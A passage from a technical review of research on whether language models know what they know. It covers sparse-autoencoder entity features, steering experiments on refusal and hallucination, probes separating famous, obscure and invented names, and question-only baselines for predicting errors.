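Here d is the feature's direction and α is the steering strength. They applied the steering at the last token of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the question, with α between 400 and 550.

Adding the unknown-entity direction made the model refuse almost every question, for all four types of entity. Adding the known-entity direction lowered refusals only slightly. To check whether any push of that size would cause refusals, the results were compared with the average for ten randomly chosen features at the same layer and strength. In individual examples, adding the unknown-entity direction made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player, and adding the known-entity direction made it invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it normally declines to discuss.

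They also removed the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights, so that no layer could write along it, and refusals fell sharply. Removing the direction is arguably better evidence than adding it, because removal doesn't force the hidden states to an extreme value. But it also deletes everything else the model writes along that direction.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had not been trained to refuse, yet the directions they found controlled refusal in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues infer that chat training connected refusal to a signal already present in the base model. This favours self-knowledge over a habit of refusing certain kinds of question, since the base model would have used the signal for something else.

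Some attention heads, the units within a layer that move information between tokens, carry facts from a name to the end of the prompt. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one such head in layer 18 promotes words like "Clippers" and "Raptors". These heads pay more attention to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention to a known name, and adding the known-entity direction increased their attention to an unknown one. These directions may therefore help determine whether the model looks up facts at all.

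Effects in the other models were weaker. Ferrando and colleagues compared each feature's effect on attention with those of ten random features. The top unknown-entity feature reduced attention significantly more than nine of the random features in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma 2 9B, the top feature did so for only one, and the second-ranked feature for nine. Llama already refused most questions about unknown entities, and adding its known-entity direction did not reduce refusals.

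### Known-answer features in Claude

Researchers at Anthropic have traced the features behind Claude 3.5 Haiku's default refusal. A group of "can't answer" features is active whenever a user asks the assistant a question, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. When the question is about something familiar to the model, "known answer" features suppress the group and the model answers. Claude answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, it replies that it can't find a record of him. When the researchers turned up the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

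The researchers also traced an error in which Claude, asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, gave a famous one that he did not write. Several of the known-answer and known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the features were inactive and the model said it couldn't name a paper.

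In the Karpathy case, the model recognised the name but couldn't recall a paper. If that case is typical, the signal that controls refusal is closer to entity familiarity than to knowledge of specific facts. This is only one example, so we can't tell from it how often such misfires happen.

However, the researchers also report that turning up the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question. In general, the interventions had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity, which the researchers take as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

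### What a push of that size can show

Steering can show that a feature affects refusal, but not that it tracks what the model knows. A direction that was active on a random half of all names, but fed into refusal, would pass the steering test just as well as one that tracked knowledge perfectly. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity feature is a better detector than the unknown-entity feature (0.874 against 0.745), but steering it barely changes how often the model refuses.

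Steering changes a model's known-entity and unknown-entity features without changing what the model knows, so it can't test whether those features reflect self-knowledge. It can show that the features affect the model's output, which would address Belinkov's objection that a model may never use the information a probe decodes. Even that evidence depends on whether the steered activations resemble any that occur without steering.

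The published experiments steered with a strength of about twice the norm of the hidden state, which pushed the chat model's unknown-entity feature well above its usual range. Che and Li calculated that each unit of the steering coefficient α raises the feature's value by about 0.28, so α = 400 adds about 113. On 400 questions about unknown entities, the feature had a median of 4.8 and a maximum of 31.7 without steering. Steering raised the median to about 118.

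Che and Li reproduced the main effect. Steering at a strength of 400 raised refusals from 33% to 79% on 400 new questions, as judged by another language model. The original method, matching stock phrases, counted 92% of the same answers as refusals, so the near-total refusal in the first study is partly due to its counting method.

Next they set the feature to chosen values at the last token of the name only. At 15.5, near the top of its normal range, refusals rose from 37.0% to 38.5%, which could easily be noise. At 117.8 they reached 49.0%. An example from Ferrando and colleagues fits this pattern. Asked about a player called Leo Barnhorst, the unsteered model says he was born in Berlin. With a push of 100 it still answers, saying "Germany", but with a push of 200 it refuses. By Che and Li's arithmetic, a push of 200 adds about 56 to the feature, taking it well past its natural maximum.

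The same arithmetic casts less doubt on the attention results. Ferrando and colleagues compared attention scores across models at a strength of 100 for Gemma, which would add about 28 to the unknown-entity feature. That is close to the top of the feature's natural range, rather than several times beyond it. The evidence that the feature affects how the model looks up facts may therefore be sounder than the evidence that it causes refusals.

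### Swapping natural values

Che and Li also swapped a feature's natural values between questions, pairing each question about a known entity with one of the same form about an unknown entity. Gemma refused 58% of the questions about unknown entities and 30% of those about known ones, a gap of 28 percentage points. If the feature caused the gap, swapping its values should close it. Che and Li ran the same test on the direction from the average hidden state of known names to that of unknown names, in both Gemma and Llama. The table gives the share of each model's gap that a swap closed.

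| What they copied | Model | Unknown value into a question about a known name | Known value into a question about an unknown name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature | Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| Known-entity feature | Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Known–unknown direction | Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Known–unknown direction | Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

None of the four single-feature effects was clearly different from zero. With only 148 pairs, the estimates are imprecise, and the true value behind the 12% estimate could be anything from slightly negative to 34%. But a feature that carried most of the difference between answering and refusing would have shown up.

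Names with rare and common aliases gave a similar result. Copying the whole hidden state from a question with the common name to one with the rare name recovered 10.6 of the 11.2 points of lost accuracy. Copying only the known-entity feature's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points, so the information was present at that token but this feature didn't carry it.

The known–unknown direction did much better, so the weak results don't mean that familiarity has no effect on refusal. In Llama, giving a known name the value of an unknown one closed 89% of the gap, at strengths that occur in ordinary runs. The reverse swap did almost nothing, perhaps because other parts of the model kept the refusal going. Gemma showed the opposite pattern. But this direction is the average difference between two groups of names, so it also contains anything else that differs between them, such as rarity or length.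 It is the best evidence from Che and Li's tests on names that the model uses a signal, though it is also the least specific about what that signal is.

The weak effect of the swaps could also be consistent with the large effect of removing the direction from the weights. Che and Li checked their methods on a direction for refusing on instruction. Removing it at one layer and one token lowered refusals by 5 or 6 points, while removing it everywhere lowered them by 45. A signal that the model writes at many layers and tokens may persist after any single edit. Ferrando and colleagues removed the unknown-entity direction everywhere, so their result may show that the direction matters across the whole run even if its value at the name token matters little.

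### Other features and other models

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found, in the same chat model, that detecting invented entities well does not guarantee control over refusals. They asked 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real ones. A linear probe separated the two groups perfectly from layer 5 onwards. One autoencoder feature in layer 22 fired on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, but multiplying it by up to 50 left refusals unchanged. Adding the average difference between the two groups' activations made the model refuse less often. They estimate that the direction for detecting invented names is nearly perpendicular to the one that produces refusals, at an angle of about 83°.

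The perfect detection scores are weak evidence of knowledge, since the names were easy to spot. The length of the name's input vector, before any layer had processed it, was enough to classify 83% of them correctly. The steering failures are more informative because they show that a feature can be an excellent detector without being useful for steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes more generally between features that respond to the input and features that affect the output. Ferrando and colleagues chose their two features by detection alone, then found that one of them also worked for steering.

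Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, repeated the search on a much larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. The best feature reached an AUROC of 0.814, against 0.887 for an ordinary linear probe, a difference within the margin of error. The entity-recognition signal again peaked in the middle of the network, so the finding isn't limited to small models. But steering the single feature did not make the model better at choosing when to refuse and when to answer.

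Removing 200 features at once had a large harmful effect, four to eight standard deviations beyond that of removing random sets of the same size. On entities labelled known, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77% and right answers fell from 8% to none. Vicentino concludes that the features belong to a circuit that can induce hallucination but not correct it. The model was right about "known" entities only 8% of the time before the removal, which raises doubts about the labels or the grading.

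Other groups have reported more encouraging results. Ardoin and colleagues took a steering direction from questions about celebrities and applied it to the other categories. The model invented answers less often, and at moderate steering strengths it could still answer questions about real entities. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* reports that refusal steering in Gemma-4-12B worked better than random pushes of equal size.

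### A feature for undisclosed facts

The features described so far concern names. Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a feature that predicts whether a particular answer will be wrong. They excluded questions the model refused and compared its hidden states before right and wrong answers, at a marker that opens the model's turn. The token there is the same in every prompt, so any difference must come from the question. The best feature in Gemma 2B, an older and smaller model, predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.732.

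On ordinary text, this feature fires on statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, such as a fire whose cause "remains under investigation", a game whose platforms have not been announced, or a patient whose condition the police did not disclose. One interpretation is that the model has a general concept of missing information and applies it to itself when it can't find an answer. That would be self-knowledge, and closer to the fact-level kind than what the entity features provide.

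But the feature could also be responding to questions whose answers are often missing from public text. The test questions ask for attributes ranging from a city's country to its elevation, and from a film's genre to its screenwriter. Some attributes are surely harder than others for any model, so a feature that responded only to the kind of question would predict errors better than chance. Ferrando and colleagues chose a feature that works for each type of entity separately, which rules out a feature that only distinguishes songs from cities, but not one that distinguishes between attributes.

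They used this feature only to predict errors and did not steer with it, so it is unclear whether it affects the model's behavior. Other features linked to correct answers don't seem to have much effect individually. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) found that removing 300 of them one at a time changed calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, by an average of about 0.01 percentage points.

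Ferrando and colleagues write in the abstract on the conference website that their work "shows that models can have self-knowledge", but in the paper's abstract they write that it "suggests that models might have self-knowledge". They add that this self-knowledge may be specific to the way models recall facts. The cautious wording fits the evidence better. The song test suggests that the entity features respond to what a model has read, so they are plausibly a form of familiarity. But they miss many unfamiliar names, and nobody has shown that they track individual facts.

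## Experiments with famous, obscure and invented names

If researchers change only the name in a question, any difference in the model's hidden states must come from the name. That makes it easier to tell what a probe picks up, as long as the names differ mainly in how well the model knows them. Three studies from 2026 use this design. To decide which names a model should recognise, one uses fame, one uses Wikipedia page views and one uses how often the name appears in the training text.

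### One question about 504 names

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish language models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. For each of four domains (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), it used 42 famous names, such as the footballer Robert Lewandowski, 42 obscure but real ones, and 42 invented ones in the style of "Roman Lewandowicz". The prompt asks, in Polish, who the person is and requests a one-sentence answer.

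Brzezinka took the hidden states from the last token of the prompt, which comes shortly after the name and is the same in every prompt within a domain. The last token of the name gives slightly higher scores, but it may be rare, and a rare token can produce unusual activations whether or not the model knows the person.

One of the two detectors was an ordinary linear probe. The other needs no training and measures how concentrated a layer's activity is. For the MLP activations a₁, a₂, … of one layer, it computes

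pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σ aⱼ²

IPR = Σ pᵢ²

where IPR stands for inverse participation ratio, and 1/IPR is roughly the number of neurons that share the activity. Four equally active neurons give an IPR of 0.25, which corresponds to four neurons. If one of them has 97% of the total, the IPR is 0.94, or about one neuron. Brzezinka also computed the entropy of the p values and reported the better of the two measures as "dispersion". Like the sparse autoencoder features, dispersion isn't trained on the labels, although they still determine which layer and measure come out best.

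The table gives AUROCs for athletes, as ranges over the four models. The token-count column shows how well the number of tokens in a name alone separates the two groups.

| Comparison | Token count | Dispersion | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous vs invented | 0.61–0.68 | 0.95–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Famous vs obscure real | 0.52–0.69 | 0.97–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Obscure real vs invented | 0.52–0.64 | 0.70–0.82 | 0.82–0.91 |

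Name length can't explain the first row. For writers and musicians, token count performed at chance (0.50 to 0.51), while the probe scored about 0.99 or higher.

### How high luck can reach

Chance alone would give scores above 0.5 here. Each result is the best of several dozen layers on only 84 names, so some layer will separate the groups fairly well by luck. Brzezinka also counts an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, since a score that ranks the groups backwards separates them just as well, and this raises the score expected by chance further.

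To measure how high a detector could score by chance, Brzezinka randomly shuffled the labels, reran the whole analysis, including the choice of the best layer, and recorded the top score. Brzezinka repeated this 10,000 times for dispersion and 1,000 times for the probe. The chance scores averaged about 0.65. Their 95th percentile, which the paper calls the selection-aware permutation floor, was between 0.70 and 0.74 depending on the model and detector.

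The scores for famous names are far above this floor. When Brzezinka chose the layer using half of the names and tested it on the other half, the probe still averaged 0.98 to 0.99. The last row of the table is less clear. Neither group in it is famous, so a signal that only tracks familiarity should do little better than luck. Dispersion in the smallest model scored 0.70, which is no better than luck, but the probe scored at least 0.82 in every model.

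Brzezinka treats the dispersion scores in that row, 0.70 to 0.82, as an upper limit on what the form of the invented names contributes to the first row, and adds that the models may be slightly familiar with some of the obscure names. This limit is clearly below 0.95. The same reasoning would give the probe a limit of 0.82 to 0.91, which leaves a much smaller gap.

The second row contains only real names, so odd features of invented names can't explain its result, which holds in all four domains with scores of 0.96 to 1.00. But Brzezinka chose the groups by fame, so page views would separate them too. A better test holds fame fixed by giving the same names to a model trained on less text about Poland.

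Brzezinka did this with two sizes of Google's Gemma 4. Dispersion separated famous from invented names about as well as in Bielik for cities and writers (0.92 to 1.00), but less well for athletes and musicians (0.66 to 0.87), who are mostly famous only in Poland. Brzezinka attributes the drop to Gemma's unfamiliarity with these people, since the two models described only 3 and 7 of the 42 famous athletes correctly. But accuracy is a poor measure of familiarity here, because the smallest Bielik described none of them correctly and still scored 0.95. Gemma's lower scores on the same names are better evidence that the signal depends on the model.

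### The wording of the question

Probes trained on one group of people worked almost perfectly on the others, scoring 0.985 to 0.998. Probes trained on cities sometimes did badly on people, with scores as low as 0.64. This drop could mean that models represent familiar places and familiar people differently, but it could also come from the prompts, because Polish uses one word to ask who a person is and another to ask what a place is.

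Brzezinka therefore reran cities and writers with a question that suits both, "What do you know about …?" Probes trained on writers then scored 0.999 to 1.000 on cities in every model. Much of the apparent difference between people and places thus came from the wording. Some of it remained when probes were trained on cities and tested on writers. These probes scored 0.98 in the smallest model and only 0.82 in the largest.

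A follow-up by the same researcher, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, replaced the Polish question with an English one and left the names unchanged. Probes trained in one language kept 96% to 101% of their AUROC in the other. When the test also used names the probes had not seen in training, the Bielik probes kept 98% to 100%, but the Gemma 4 probes kept only 74% to 93%.

### Ten bands of popularity

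Separating famous names from invented ones is easy, and a probe that scores 0.99 on this task can't show whether familiarity comes in degrees. The follow-up therefore uses 1,200 real Polish names, sorted into ten equal bands by their page views on Polish Wikipedia, and 240 invented names. It tests twelve models from four families: Bielik, PLLuM (which adapts Llama and Mistral models by further training on Polish text), Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3. For each model, the study trains a probe to separate names in the three most-viewed bands from invented ones, then checks whether the probe's scores for all the real names rise with page views.

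The measure is Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. It averaged 0.35 to 0.57 across domains for the Bielik models and 0.28 to 0.36 for PLLuM, but at most 0.11 for Gemma 4 and Qwen3. Because the names were the same for all twelve models, a probe that detected only visible features of a name should have produced similar correlations in every family, unless the models differ a lot in how well they encode those features.

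The comparison between PLLuM and the models it came from is even more informative. The correlation was 0.10 for Mistral-NeMo-12B and 0.28 for its Polish-trained descendant, and 0.19 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.36 for its descendant. As in the thought experiment about Wilson Brown, the architecture, tokenizer and names stayed fixed while the training text changed, and the scores changed with it.

The effect is modest, however, as a correlation of 0.28 accounts for about 8% of the variation in rank. Polish training could also improve a model's general sense of Polish names. Because the study trained a new probe for each model, the probes may not all use the same signal.

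The separation of real from invented names is harder to attribute to familiarity. The largest model in each of the four families told them apart with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93. The study matched the two groups on token count, which alone predicted the group at close to chance. However, a classifier given only short letter sequences from the names reached 0.786. The paper describes this as the most that spelling can contribute, but a language model has read far more Polish names than a small classifier has, so it could be better at judging whether a name looks right without recognising anyone.

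Qwen3-14B's probe separated real from invented names at 0.86, although its scores barely followed popularity and the model gave mostly correct answers about only 7 of 240 real names. If the model had little familiarity with these people, the probe was probably detecting something about how the names were built.

### Counting names in the training text

Page views only approximate a model's exposure to an entity, which can be counted directly when the training corpus is public. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) searched 7.4 trillion tokens of the OLMo models' training corpus for 2,000 entities and their alternative names. The Spearman correlation between page views and these counts was 0.76 overall, but only 0.10 among the entities with the lowest counts.

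Part of that drop comes from how the entities were selected. For each type of entity, Mozafari and colleagues kept the 200 with the highest counts and the 200 with the lowest, out of 5,000. Comparing extremes raises the overall correlation, and looking within a narrow group lowers it. Still, page views seem to be a poor guide to which of two obscure names appeared more often in a model's training data, so the lower bands in the Polish dataset are probably only loosely ordered by exposure. When Mozafari and colleagues asked the larger OLMo model which of two entities was more popular, its judgments correlated with the counts better than page views did, at 0.31 against 0.10 for the rarest entities. The model may therefore have some information about its own exposure that page views don't capture.

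Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, used counts to check their invented names. They studied Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters trained only on The Pile, a public text collection. They took facts from Wikipedia, such as the birthplace of the Australian cyclist Allan Peiper, and had Gemma 4 31B write replacement names that would suit someone of the same background. They then trained linear probes on the last token of each name to distinguish real names from invented ones.

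The probes reached an AUROC above 0.9 in models with more than 2 billion parameters, and did best just before the middle layer. Srinivas and colleagues conclude that the hidden states encode whether an entity occurred in the training data. For each kind of fact, they counted how often a sample of 1,000 names, half of them real, occurred in The Pile's training split. The median real name occurred between 112 and 1,989 times, depending on the kind of fact, and the median invented name between 0 and 2 times. So for most names, the label "real" or "invented" matches whether the name occurred in the training data, but the probe learned to separate real names from invented ones, and the study did not check whether the model had seen each name.

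One of their results fits the exposure explanation. The probes did worst on people's places of birth and death, the categories in which the most invented names appeared in The Pile. If a probe detects exposure, it should classify those names as seen, which would count as an error. But convincing names may also be easier to invent for people than for companies or television programmes.

The study has no text-only baseline, and spelling has the most influence at the last token of a name. The invented names may also share a style, since Gemma wrote them all. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected 44,782 stories from 20 models and found that, under ordinary prompting, two characters picked at random from a model's stories shared a first name 7.3% of the time on average. Each model has its own favourite names, and "Elara"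 is typical of Gemma. Srinivas and colleagues asked for names to match particular people, which should reduce the effect, but a probe could still learn to recognise Gemma's naming habits instead of Pythia's lack of knowledge.

Counting how often one name appears in the training data also understates a model's exposure to people who go by several names, and overstates its exposure to people who share a name with others. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked Pythia-12B the same factual questions under different names for the same entity, such as "David Guetta" and "Jack Back" for the French DJ. In a preliminary test, 23.7% of the pairs had one right and one wrong answer. Accuracy rose both with the frequency of the particular name and with how often the entity appeared under any name.

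### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

None of these results shows that a model can say anything true about the names it recognises. Brzezinka had each Bielik model describe every athlete five times, and used Claude Opus 4.8 to grade the descriptions of the famous athletes. The strict standard required all five answers to be factually correct. The lenient standard allowed omissions, but required the right identity and sport and no major invented achievements.

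| Model | Famous athletes described correctly, strict (of 42) | Lenient (of 42) | Probe AUROC, famous vs invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0 | 6 | 0.99 |
| 4.5B | 2 | 16 | 1.00 |
| 7B | 10 | 24 | 0.99 |
| 11B | 19 | 33 | 1.00 |

The strict counts are probably too harsh, since the grader also failed answers that hit the length limit. Under both standards, the smallest model already recognizes names as well as the test can measure, while reliability rises steeply with model size. In a typical error, the model identifies the right person but adds a prize they never won, such as a world championship for Lewandowski.

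The gap between recognising a name and knowing a fact about it could simply reflect how often each appears in text. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) points out that texts mention a famous bridge thousands of times but give its opening year in only a small fraction of those mentions. In its tests, the gap was wider for more prominent names. Models wrongly answered 37% to 47% of questions about founding years, compared with under 1% for capitals, perhaps because any four-digit number looks plausible as a year.

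Brzezinka then tested whether the detectors could predict which famous athletes a model would get wrong, with erratic results. In the most evenly balanced comparison, on the smallest model, the probe scored 0.58, lower than the 0.68 from a single random shuffle of the labels. On the largest model it scored 0.93, but only 9 of the 42 athletes were in the error group, and the score achievable by chance is presumably higher with 42 names than the 0.70 to 0.74 for 84. Brzezinka considers the 0.93 suggestive and the overall result mostly negative.

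The paper adds that semantic entropy, calculated from the five answers, succeeds "precisely where dispersion fails", with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.87 for predicting errors. But those figures cover all 126 athletes, including the 84 obscure and invented ones. If every answer about those 84 counts as wrong, the largest model has 107 wrong athletes and 19 right ones. A detector that ranked the 84 above all the famous names, and was at chance among the famous, would have an AUROC of

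(84 + 0.5 × 23) / 107 = 0.89

which is higher than the 0.87 for semantic entropy. The comparison therefore doesn't show that semantic entropy predicts errors about familiar people any better.

*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied correctness in OLMo 2 using exact counts of how often entities occur in the training text. On multiple-choice questions about entities that occur only once, the 7-billion-parameter model was right 54% of the time, compared with 87% for frequent entities and 25% for guessing. A linear probe for whether the answer was right scored 84 out of 100 on the once-only entities. Ye and colleagues infer that the model encodes rare facts it fails to express. But accuracy and the probe's score measure different things, and a probe can distinguish right answers from wrong ones even if the model didn't know the correct answers to the questions it got wrong.

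Their probes also did much better on questions drawn from the training text (71 to 83) than on questions about later events (51 to 64). A knowledge signal would produce this gap, but so could the way the later questions were chosen. Ye and colleagues kept only later questions that all three sizes of the model failed every time without answer options, so any right answers with options were mostly lucky guesses, which no probe could be expected to predict.

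A fact-level signal may exist in some models and not in others. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared probes for correctness with classifiers given only the question's text and category. In Qwen3-1.7B, the hidden states added at most 3 percentage points of accuracy, and nothing on obscure facts. In Llama 3.2 3B, they added 21 to 25 points on two standard question sets, and most of that gain remained when Kazei tested a probe on a different set from the one it was trained on. Kazei notes that Meta trained the Llama 3 models to refuse questions they tend to answer confidently and wrongly, which might be the reason. A subject's popularity will not help detect errors that draw on real associations, because these become more common as subjects become better known. Cheang and colleagues found them in 1% of answers about the least-viewed subjects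 and 14% about the most-viewed.

### From recognition to refusal

Models that recognise names don't necessarily use that information when they answer. The Bielik models gave 2,520 answers about athletes, of which two were refusals and one was hedged, even though two thirds of the questions were about obscure or invented people. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals, but under the same prompt Gemma-4-12B refused in all five attempts for 28 of the obscure athletes, 24 of the invented ones and 7 of the famous ones.

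Those seven cases link the familiarity signal to refusal without any intervention. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* reports that dispersion, at a layer chosen for a different purpose, separated them from the other famous athletes with an AUROC of 0.955. Gemma tended to refuse when a famous athlete's name scored as less familiar. Within the obscure and invented groups, the same score predicted refusals barely better than chance.

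The study then steered the model. It computed the average hidden state for famous athletes at layer 30 of 48, subtracted the average for obscure and invented ones, and scaled the difference to a unit direction d. While the model wrote its answer, it replaced the hidden state at every token with

h + α · (‖h‖ / √3840) · d

where 3,840 is the number of entries in h. Pushing famous athletes towards "unfamiliar" with α = −24 raised refusals from 24% to 100%. Pushing the other two groups towards "familiar" with α = 8 lowered them from 73% to zero, and the model fluently made up biographies instead.

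By this formula, a strength of 24 is about 39% of the hidden state's length, and a strength of 8 is about 13%. Both are far smaller than the pushes in the Gemma 2 experiments, so Che and Li's objection to those is weaker here. Random pushes of the same size never caused a refusal and often ruined the text. But the steering acted on every token of the answer, whereas the model recognizes a name while it processes the question. The study also tested the direction on the same athletes used to derive it, and the direction may include popularity or spelling as well as familiarity.

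These refusals also depend on more than familiarity. On the larger dataset, Gemma refused 52% to 64% of questions about real people and 3% of questions about real cities, which looks like a tendency to refuse biographical questions.

Pythia had no such habit, since it is trained only to continue text. Srinivas and colleagues tested whether it would become vaguer about names it had never seen, for example by writing that someone was born in "his hometown" instead of a named city. The 1.4- and 12-billion-parameter models overwhelmingly named something specific for both real and invented people. The smaller models gave a vague but correct ending a higher probability than a specific but wrong one, while the larger models did the reverse. This is perhaps unsurprising, because a sentence in The Pile that begins "Allan Peiper was born in" will nearly always name a place.

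## Predicting errors without looking inside the model

A question can be a strong clue to whether a model will get it wrong, so a predictor with no information about the model may score nearly as well as a probe. If it does, the probe's score is weak evidence of self-knowledge. Few studies of hallucination probes include such a predictor.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, built a predictor of this kind. They treat a hidden state as a mixture of question-side and model-side information. Question-side information, such as the question's topic or format, could be the same for any model. Model-side information is specific to the model, such as whether it has the fact and how confident it is. They count only the use of model-side information as self-awareness, which is close to self-knowledge as defined here.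 Their probe reads the hidden state at the point where the answer begins, because a probe that sees a finished answer might judge it from its text alone.

### What a question gives away

Seo and colleagues describe three main shortcuts that let a probe predict errors from the question alone.

An incomplete answer key can make errors predictable from the question alone. One prompt in ParaRel, a set of short factual prompts, is about the field Daniel Bernoulli worked in, and the only accepted answer is "physics". Bernoulli also worked in mathematics and medicine, so a model that answers "mathematics" is right but gets marked wrong. If this happens often, a probe can learn that answers to questions about someone's field tend to be marked wrong, and it would then be predicting faults in the answer key.

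Another shortcut is the topic. A model that has learned more science than history will make more errors on history questions, so a probe that only recognises the topic will do fairly well. On ParaRel, the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-3-8B is close to 0 or 1 for many topics, so the topic is a strong predictor of whether an answer is correct. Such a probe fails on exceptions within a topic. If the model is weak in history but knows a lot about Abraham Lincoln, the probe will still flag its answers about Lincoln.

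The third shortcut is the type of question. A model that guesses will be right about half the time on yes-or-no questions, but rarely when the answer is a name or a number. On Mintaka, another question set, LLaMA-3-8B answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly and 40% of the numerical ones.

Some tests of self-knowledge can be solved almost entirely from information in the question. The SelfAware dataset asks models to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones, such as whether the model likes going to the mountains. The correct label is the same for every model, regardless of what it knows, so Seo and colleagues argue that the task measures reading comprehension.

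### A small encoder in place of the model

Removing every shortcut by hand is impractical, so Seo and colleagues estimate the shortcuts' combined effect. They record whether the model answers each question correctly, then train a three-layer neural network to predict this from the model's hidden states. This probe is more flexible than a linear one.

Next they give only the question to sBERT, a sentence encoder that turns a text into a vector summarising its meaning. It has 22.7 million parameters, against 8 billion for LLaMA-3-8B. They train a new network of the same design on these vectors to predict the same right and wrong answers. They call its score the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE). The encoder has no information about LLaMA's hidden states, so they treat the difference as the contribution of self-awareness:

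model-side contribution ≈ AUROC(probe) − AUROC(question only)

On six question sets, the question-only predictor reached AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.83 for LLaMA-3-8B. Seo and colleagues point out that earlier papers reported scores above 0.80 on such sets without comparing them with a question-only predictor.

The table shows the results for ParaRel and for Explain, a set of long answers to prompts such as "Please give me an explanation about 'Simone Biles'". "New topics" means the training and test questions came from different topics. The last column is the question-only score minus 0.5, divided by the probe's score minus 0.5.

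| Test | Question only | Probe | Share matched by the question alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, same topics | 0.8261 | 0.8876 | 84% |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.5755 | 0.7034 | 37% |
| Explain, same topics | 0.6940 | 0.8468 | 56% |
| Explain, new topics | 0.6189 | 0.6855 | 64% |

On ParaRel with the same topics, a question-only encoder with no access to LLaMA achieves about 84% of the probe's performance above chance (0.3261/0.3876). On new topics both scores fall, but the encoder's falls further, to 0.08 above chance, compared with 0.20 for the probe. The probe therefore has some information that the encoder lacks.

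On Explain, by contrast, the probe loses 0.16 on new topics and the question-only share rises slightly. Seo and colleagues conclude that probes of this kind generalise poorly to long answers. This counts against the idea that separating topics reveals a stable core of self-knowledge, although long answers are also harder to grade, since a single false detail makes an answer count as wrong.

They also tested a simpler signal, telling the model to answer in one word and averaging the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. On ParaRel this score was far below the probe's on familiar topics (0.69 against 0.89), but slightly above it on new ones (0.73 against 0.70). A single number can't carry much information about the topic, so this score could rely on topic less than the probe could. This is modest evidence that LLaMA has a usable signal of its own uncertainty, and that the probe relies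 on topic when the topics are familiar. Confidence also depends on the question, though, since some questions have only a few plausible answers.

### What the subtraction measures

Subtracting the question-only AUROC from the probe's AUROC assumes that AUROCs are additive, which they generally aren't. An AUROC can't exceed 1, so if a predictor that sees only the question reaches 0.83, the probe can improve on it by at most 0.17, however much information it reads from the model.

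A simple statistical model shows how much this matters. Suppose question-side and model-side information give two independent scores, each normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong answers, and the probe combines them as well as possible. Let z be the point on the standard normal curve with a fraction of the area equal to the AUROC below it. Then

z(probe)² = z(question)² + z(model)²

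For ParaRel with the same topics, z is 1.214 for the probe and 0.939 for the question, which gives a z of 0.769 for the model-side score. That corresponds to an AUROC of 0.78 for the model-side score alone, although subtracting the question's AUROC from the probe's gives only 0.06. On new topics, the same calculation gives an AUROC of 0.69.

Seo and colleagues report that the model-side contribution roughly doubles on new topics, from 0.06 to 0.13, and take this as a sign that probes use model-side information more when shortcuts are weaker. Under these assumptions, however, the model-side signal weakens on new topics. The assumptions are surely not exactly right, but the result shows that the direction of the change depends on how we combine the scores. The new-topic test also uses different questions, which may be easier or harder to predict.

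Seo and colleagues assume that the encoder is too small to have much factual knowledge, and that any it has is independent of LLaMA's. But even a small encoder may have learned from its training text which names are famous. The prompts in Explain differ only in the name, so the question-only predictor must get its information from the name. It still scored 0.62 on new topics, perhaps because it can distinguish famous names from obscure ones or recognise the kind of thing being named.

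The error can also go the other way. LLaMA may detect that a question is ambiguous or that a name is unusual when the small encoder does not. The subtraction would count this as model-side information, although another large model could detect it too. The estimate may therefore be too high or too low, and Seo and colleagues call it approximate.

### Adding the answer and its probabilities

A stricter comparison gives the outside predictor everything except the hidden states. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) trained separate classifiers on the answer's identity, its surface features (such as length), its full text, the prompt, and signals from generation (including token probabilities and agreement among repeated answers). They combined the classifiers' scores and measured how much the AUROC improved when they added a classifier trained on hidden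 states.

In one task, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had to recall catalogue codes for cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses. An answer counted as wrong if it contained a code that doesn't exist. The other task was to answer multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity.

| Task and model | Hidden states alone | Outside information | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code recall, Qwen | 0.9438 | 0.9889 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
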